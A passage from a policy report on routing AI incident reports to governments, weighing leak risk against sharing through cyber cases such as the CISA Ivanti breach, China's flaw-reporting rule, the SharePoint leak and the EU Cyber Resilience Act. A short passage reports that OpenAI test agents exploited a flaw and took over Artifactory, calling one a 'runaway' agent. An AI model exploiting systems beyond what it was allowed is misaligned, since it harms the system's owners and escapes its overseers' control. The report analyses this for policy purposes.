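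That requires a backup contact, and the evidence again comes from a failure. *How to Report*, an EPA page from 2008, told people who couldn't reach the spill center to call the agency's regional office or the local Coast Guard. A year later, the man in Skyland tried the regional number and got the center's voicemail. A backup for AI emergencies should therefore belong to a different organization, with its own staff and phone lines. If Commerce took the reports, CISA's operations center would be a natural choice. The spill center's chief and senior officer told investigators that nobody could have left a voicemail on their hotline that day, so officials should not rely on managers' accounts of how the lines work. They should test both numbers by calling from an outside phone at night and on weekends.

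## Do extra recipients cause leaks? Evidence from cyber threat sharing

Sending a developer's warning to a backup desk as well makes it more likely that someone reads it at 3 a.m., but it also creates another place the warning could be stolen from. Cybersecurity offers the most evidence on this risk because companies have shared details of attacks and software flaws with governments and one another for decades. Nobody seems to have compared leak rates for widely and narrowly shared reports, so the evidence consists of individual cases, some proven and some only suspected.

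### Four kinds of leak

| Kind of leak | Example | What an AI report could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Theft from the recipient | Foreign spies break into an AI office's reporting portal | Unpatched flaws in the developer's network; a way past a model's safeguards |
| Careless or disloyal insiders | An official sends a report to the wrong mailing list, or sells it | An unreleased model's abilities; the name of a victim that hasn't secured its systems yet |
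| Misuse by the receiving government | An intelligence agency uses a reported router flaw for spying | A working method of attack |
| Compelled release | A court, a legislature or a public records request forces the office to hand over a report | Engineers' frank admissions; trade secrets; customers' names |

Each kind needs a different defense. Encryption can stop a thief but not an official with permission to read the file, and a public records exemption stops neither. Some releases also do more good than harm. The public knows how long OpenAI's Medicare warning waited in an inbox because the Australian government tabled its messages after a senator asked for them.

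The damage from a leak also depends on what the report is about. If a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) leaks, the developer can often block it on its own servers. If a report about an intruder leaks, the intruder learns that they have been noticed and can hide or act faster. A leaked method for making a pathogen stays dangerous indefinitely.

### A simple formula for the risk

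Suppose each of n recipients independently has the same chance p of leaking a report. The chance that none of them leaks it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 2%, the chance of a leak is about 10% with five recipients and 33% with twenty.

The 2% is hypothetical, and the formula can mislead even when p is right on average, partly because recipients differ. If four agencies each have a 0.5% chance of leaking and a fifth has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 12%. Removing the fifth agency cuts that to about 2%, while removing any one of the others barely changes it.

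Leaks are also correlated. If twenty agencies read a report on a shared portal, and the only danger is a 2% chance that someone breaks into the portal, the chance of a leak is 2%, rather than the 33% it would be if each agency independently had a 2% chance of leaking the report. But an intruder could take every report on the portal at once.

The formula also treats all copies as equally dangerous. If a developer sent the full report to one agency and a three-line notice to the other nineteen, there would still be a 33% chance that something leaked, but only a 2% chance that the full report did.

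Finally, the risk depends on how long the information stays dangerous. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a report over a year, and a patch makes the report useless to attackers after a week, there is less than a 1% chance that at least one of twenty recipients leaks it within that week.

### Break-ins and insiders

CISA, which would receive most American cyber incident reports under CIRCIA, has itself been hacked. It ran an online system in which chemical plants reported what they stored and how they protected it. On January 19, 2024, CISA ordered federal agencies to secure certain Ivanti products. CISA (2024) later told the plants in a letter that an intruder had broken into one of its own Ivanti network devices between January 23 and 26. The intruder installed a hidden program for running commands on the device and used it several times over two days.

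The intrusion is proven, but CISA found no evidence that the intruder took data or got beyond the device. CISA had encrypted all the data and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach. Still, it warned the plants that someone might have seen their security plans and their assessments of their own weaknesses, which would be very useful to a saboteur.

The program's legal authority had expired in July 2023, six months before the break-in. CISA had a reason to keep the data, since Congress might have revived the program, but the agency could have moved the data offline. Once an AI office no longer needed the dangerous details of a report, it could delete them or store them offline.

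The plants also didn't get a full explanation until CISA's letter dated June 20, 146 days after the agency detected the intrusion. Journalists had broken the news in March, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. A developer whose unpatched flaw might have leaked would need to know the same day. Holding less data limits what a thief can take, but it can also make victims harder to warn. CISA couldn't contact the people whose names the plants had submitted for terrorism checks, because it had never collected their addresses.

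US intelligence agencies have had worse losses. The National Security Agency (NSA) had kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for its own use, and in April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool for exploiting it. How the group got the tool is not publicly known. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organizations hadn't installed it, and in May the WannaCry worm used the flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers, including some in British hospitals. The CIA programmer Joshua Schulte gave WikiLeaks a large collection of the agency's hacking tools, and a court sentenced him to 40 years in prison in 2024. Schulte had helped write such tools, so most need-to-know rules would have allowed him access.

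The two cases show that even one very secretive recipient can leak, but they provide little evidence about whether adding recipients makes leaks more likely, because no company had reported these tools to the government.

### China's 48-hour rule

In 2021, China began requiring companies to report flaws in their software and devices to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. The Wire China (2025) reports that the country's cybersecurity firms are also under legal pressure to share early information they receive about flaws in other companies' software.

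In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the reports with a national response center whose partners include a branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. This is good evidence that Chinese spies can see the reports, but it doesn't show that they have used them in attacks. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that China-based hackers were using a growing number of previously unknown flaws, and that this "likely" reflected the rule's first full year. That inference is reasonable, but it rests largely on timing.

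Under the rule, the ministry can also punish people for telling the owner first. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used in a huge number of other programs, and told the volunteers who maintain it. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry.

US agencies face the same temptation to use flaws for spying, but American companies have no comparable general duty to report flaws to them.

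### The suspected leak before the SharePoint attacks

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft's products so that they can prepare defenses. According to Red Hot Cyber (2025), Microsoft told these partners about critical flaws in SharePoint, its software for storing and sharing documents, on June 24, July 3 and July 7, 2025. ProPublica reported that Microsoft's analysis showed Chinese hackers exploiting SharePoint as early as July 7. Microsoft released a patch the next day.

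Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro, itself a MAPP member, told reporters that the "likeliest scenario" was that someone in the program had used the information to build the attack, according to Cyber Security News. The timing is suspicious, but the hackers might have found the flaw themselves or learned of it after a researcher demonstrated it at a hacking contest in Berlin in May (MSPoweruser, *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*). One Chinese partner, Qi An Xin, owned 13% of the hacking contractor i-Soon, according to The Wire China. That is a serious conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that Qi An Xin leaked anything.

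If the program did leak, it was not the first time. In 2012, Microsoft expelled the Chinese firm Hangzhou DPTech for breaking its confidentiality agreement after details of a Windows flaw leaked.

In 2025, Microsoft restricted the early warnings it gives companies in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reports that these companies now get a general written description instead of code that demonstrates the attack. This looks like a sensible response to an unproven suspicion of leaks, since the companies can still prepare some defenses and a leak would give attackers less to work with. It also shows that a developer should find out whom a recipient is legally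 obliged to tell, because a report to a company in China may also reach the Chinese government.

### The EU's reporting duty for exploited flaws

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their digital products that attackers are already exploiting. They must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the schedule:

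- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem;
- general information and an initial assessment within 72 hours;
- a final report within 14 days of a patch or other fix becoming available, or for a severe incident, within a month of the 72-hour report.

The manufacturer files once, through a single online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to a national cyber response team, usually in the country where the manufacturer has its main EU office, and normally to ENISA at the same time. That team must pass it without delay to the teams in every other member state where the product is on sale, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. If the product is on sale in all 27 member states, the report reaches 28 recipients, counting the 27 national teams and ENISA. If each recipient independently had a 2% chance of leaking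 it, the chance of at least one leak would be 43%. The national teams also share some of the information with the authorities that enforce product rules.

Security experts warned about this before the law passed. Fifty-six of them signed an open letter in 2023 objecting that dozens of government agencies would get a real-time database of unpatched flaws. According to SC Magazine's summary, they predicted that the database would tempt attackers, that intelligence agencies could misuse it, and that the rule would have a chilling effect. The digital rights group EFF, which signed the letter, added that governments might put the flaws in their "offensive arsenals".

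The experts were right to worry about misuse, given the Chinese evidence. But the duty applies only to flaws that someone is already exploiting, so a leak would spread an existing attack to more people rather than create a new one. The reports due before a patch need only describe the flaw in general terms. Even that could help an attacker, who would at least learn which product to examine.

Legislators and the Commission added several safeguards. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026), the first team can delay forwarding all or part of a report if the information is too sensitive. It can also hold a report back from one country's team, or stop forwarding through the platform if the platform has suffered a security incident. In exceptional cases, the manufacturer can limit what ENISA sees at first to general information about the product and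 the attack.

A delay based on the report's sensitivity may last only as long as strictly necessary. Europalov notes that the team doesn't have to delay, and that if it chooses to, it must immediately tell ENISA the reason and when it intends to forward the report. This is a good model for an AI office because it makes forwarding the default and requires a reason for any delay, whereas California's SB 53 lets officials decide whether to forward a report at all.

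ENISA's CRA Single Reporting Platform has been running for less than three months, so there is little experience to judge. There appear to be no public signs of a leak and no published figures on how many reports the platform has received. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reports that manufacturers must type each report into a web form because the first version cannot take reports directly from a company's own software. A manufacturer that picks the wrong national team may have to file again, which would be a bad rule for an emergency. ENISA plans to accept voluntary reports of near misses later.

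The reporting duty may not apply when an AI agent exploits a flaw. OpenAI's agents took over Artifactory in July, before the duty began. If they had done so in late September, JFrog might have had to report the flaw within 24 hours. But the duty covers exploitation by a "malicious actor", and lawyers could argue about whether a runaway test agent is one.

### What happened when organizations stopped sharing

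Withholding information prevents recipients from leaking it, but also keeps it from helping anyone else. CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing program shows how quickly sharing can collapse. Since 2016, it has let agencies and companies exchange indicators, which are technical clues such as an attacker's internet address, from computer to computer in real time. The figures come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

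| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The volume fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mostly because one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators left. The agency left because of "unspecified security concerns", according to the inspector general's earlier report, as quoted in The Record. So worries about security, whether or not they were justified, led to the loss of much of the program's volume. They don't explain why half the participants left between 2020 and 2021, before the volume collapsed. The inspector general attributed the fall in participation partly to CISA's lack of a plan for recruiting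 and keeping members.

The 2024 recovery came mostly from one cybersecurity company, which joined in March and supplied more than 8 million of that year's 10.3 million entries. The total could collapse again if that company left. An AI reporting system would be even more vulnerable to losing a single participant because there are so few frontier developers.

Volume is also a poor measure of usefulness. DHS OIG (2022) found that most of the indicators lacked the context recipients needed to act on them. The participants interviewed for the 2025 report called the program useful, but only 10 of the 135 the inspector general approached gave feedback. Those who had stopped paying attention to it were presumably less likely to reply.

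### The 2015 information sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits, including under antitrust law, for sharing threat indicators with the federal government or with one another, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). It also exempts what they share with the government from public records laws and limits how regulators can use it against them. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat.

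The law's ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025. Since then, Congress has alternated between short renewals and lapses. The latest renewal runs until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The House version of the annual defense bill would extend the law for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants Congress to add limits on government pressure over online speech before it extends the law. The draft federal AI bill from June would also have extended the law through fiscal year 2035 (GovTech, 2026, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*).

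In November, 35 business groups told Congress that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the law provides. The evidence only partly supports this claim. Automated sharing fell steeply while the law was fully in force, so legal protection alone is not enough. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. A year into the legal uncertainty, he told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. This is one person's impression, but it fits the idea that partners who already trust each other can keep sharing for a while without legal protection.

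The law would cover some AI disclosures better than others. OpenAI's notice about the flaw in Artifactory is the kind of information Congress meant to cover. A finding that a model can help a novice make a pathogen probably isn't, because it doesn't describe a threat to a computer system. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he wants Congress to add threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

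### Ways to limit access

The strongest case is for sending different recipients different amounts of detail, because this reduces the harm from every kind of leak. Microsoft now does this with its partners, and CISA's automated program has separate collections for federal agencies, for all participants and for companies that sign an additional agreement. The main danger is that a notice will be too vague to use, as many of CISA's indicators are. An AI reporting form could have two parts. In the first, the engineer filing the report would state what is at risk and what to do, and an office could forward this part immediately. The second would contain prompts, test transcripts and details of the developer's network, and would stay with a few specialists. Because the engineer would already have separated the two, officials would not have to work out which sentences were dangerous before forwarding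 an urgent report.

Need-to-know rules reduce careless leaks and limit what someone can open with one stolen password. They would not have stopped Schulte, and they can slow a response if officials are unsure who qualifies. SB 53 imposes such a rule only on reports about internal use. A list of job titles that automatically qualify would reduce that doubt, and a log of who opened each report would help investigators find the source of a leak.

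Sharing labels are easier to adopt but weaker. Cybersecurity teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, in which red means recipients may not pass the information on, amber and green allow progressively wider sharing, and clear means no limit. The labels help honest recipients avoid mistakes, but they aren't legally binding. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement goes a little further by listing what members may use shared information for, such as detecting threats or testing models. A similar list in an AI law could forbid intelligence agencies from using a developer's report to attack anyone, though outsiders would find it very hard to check whether the agencies complied.

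Exemptions from public records laws address only compelled release, and not all of it, since a court or legislature may still be able to demand an exempt report. Lawmakers could limit the harm to public oversight by letting the exemption expire for everything except dangerous technical details, for example a year after the developer fixes the problem.

Officials can also brief people without giving them documents. GAO lists threat briefings among the ways federal agencies share cyber information, and CISA maintained 1,991 active security clearances for people in the private sector in 2024, according to DHS OIG. The April meeting with bank chiefs about Claude Mythos Preview was one such briefing. Briefings suit short messages to a few people, such as advice to speed up patching because a new model finds flaws much faster, but they work badly for anything engineers must copy exactly, such as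 a list of network addresses. Like the chemical reading rooms, they also don't protect a secret short enough to remember.

If a briefing leaves no record, it also prevents anyone from checking later what officials knew and when. Investigators could reconstruct the Medicare delay to the minute only because the warning was an email. An office that takes sensitive warnings by phone should therefore at least log the time, the caller, the general subject and the officials who heard the warning, but leave out the dangerous details.
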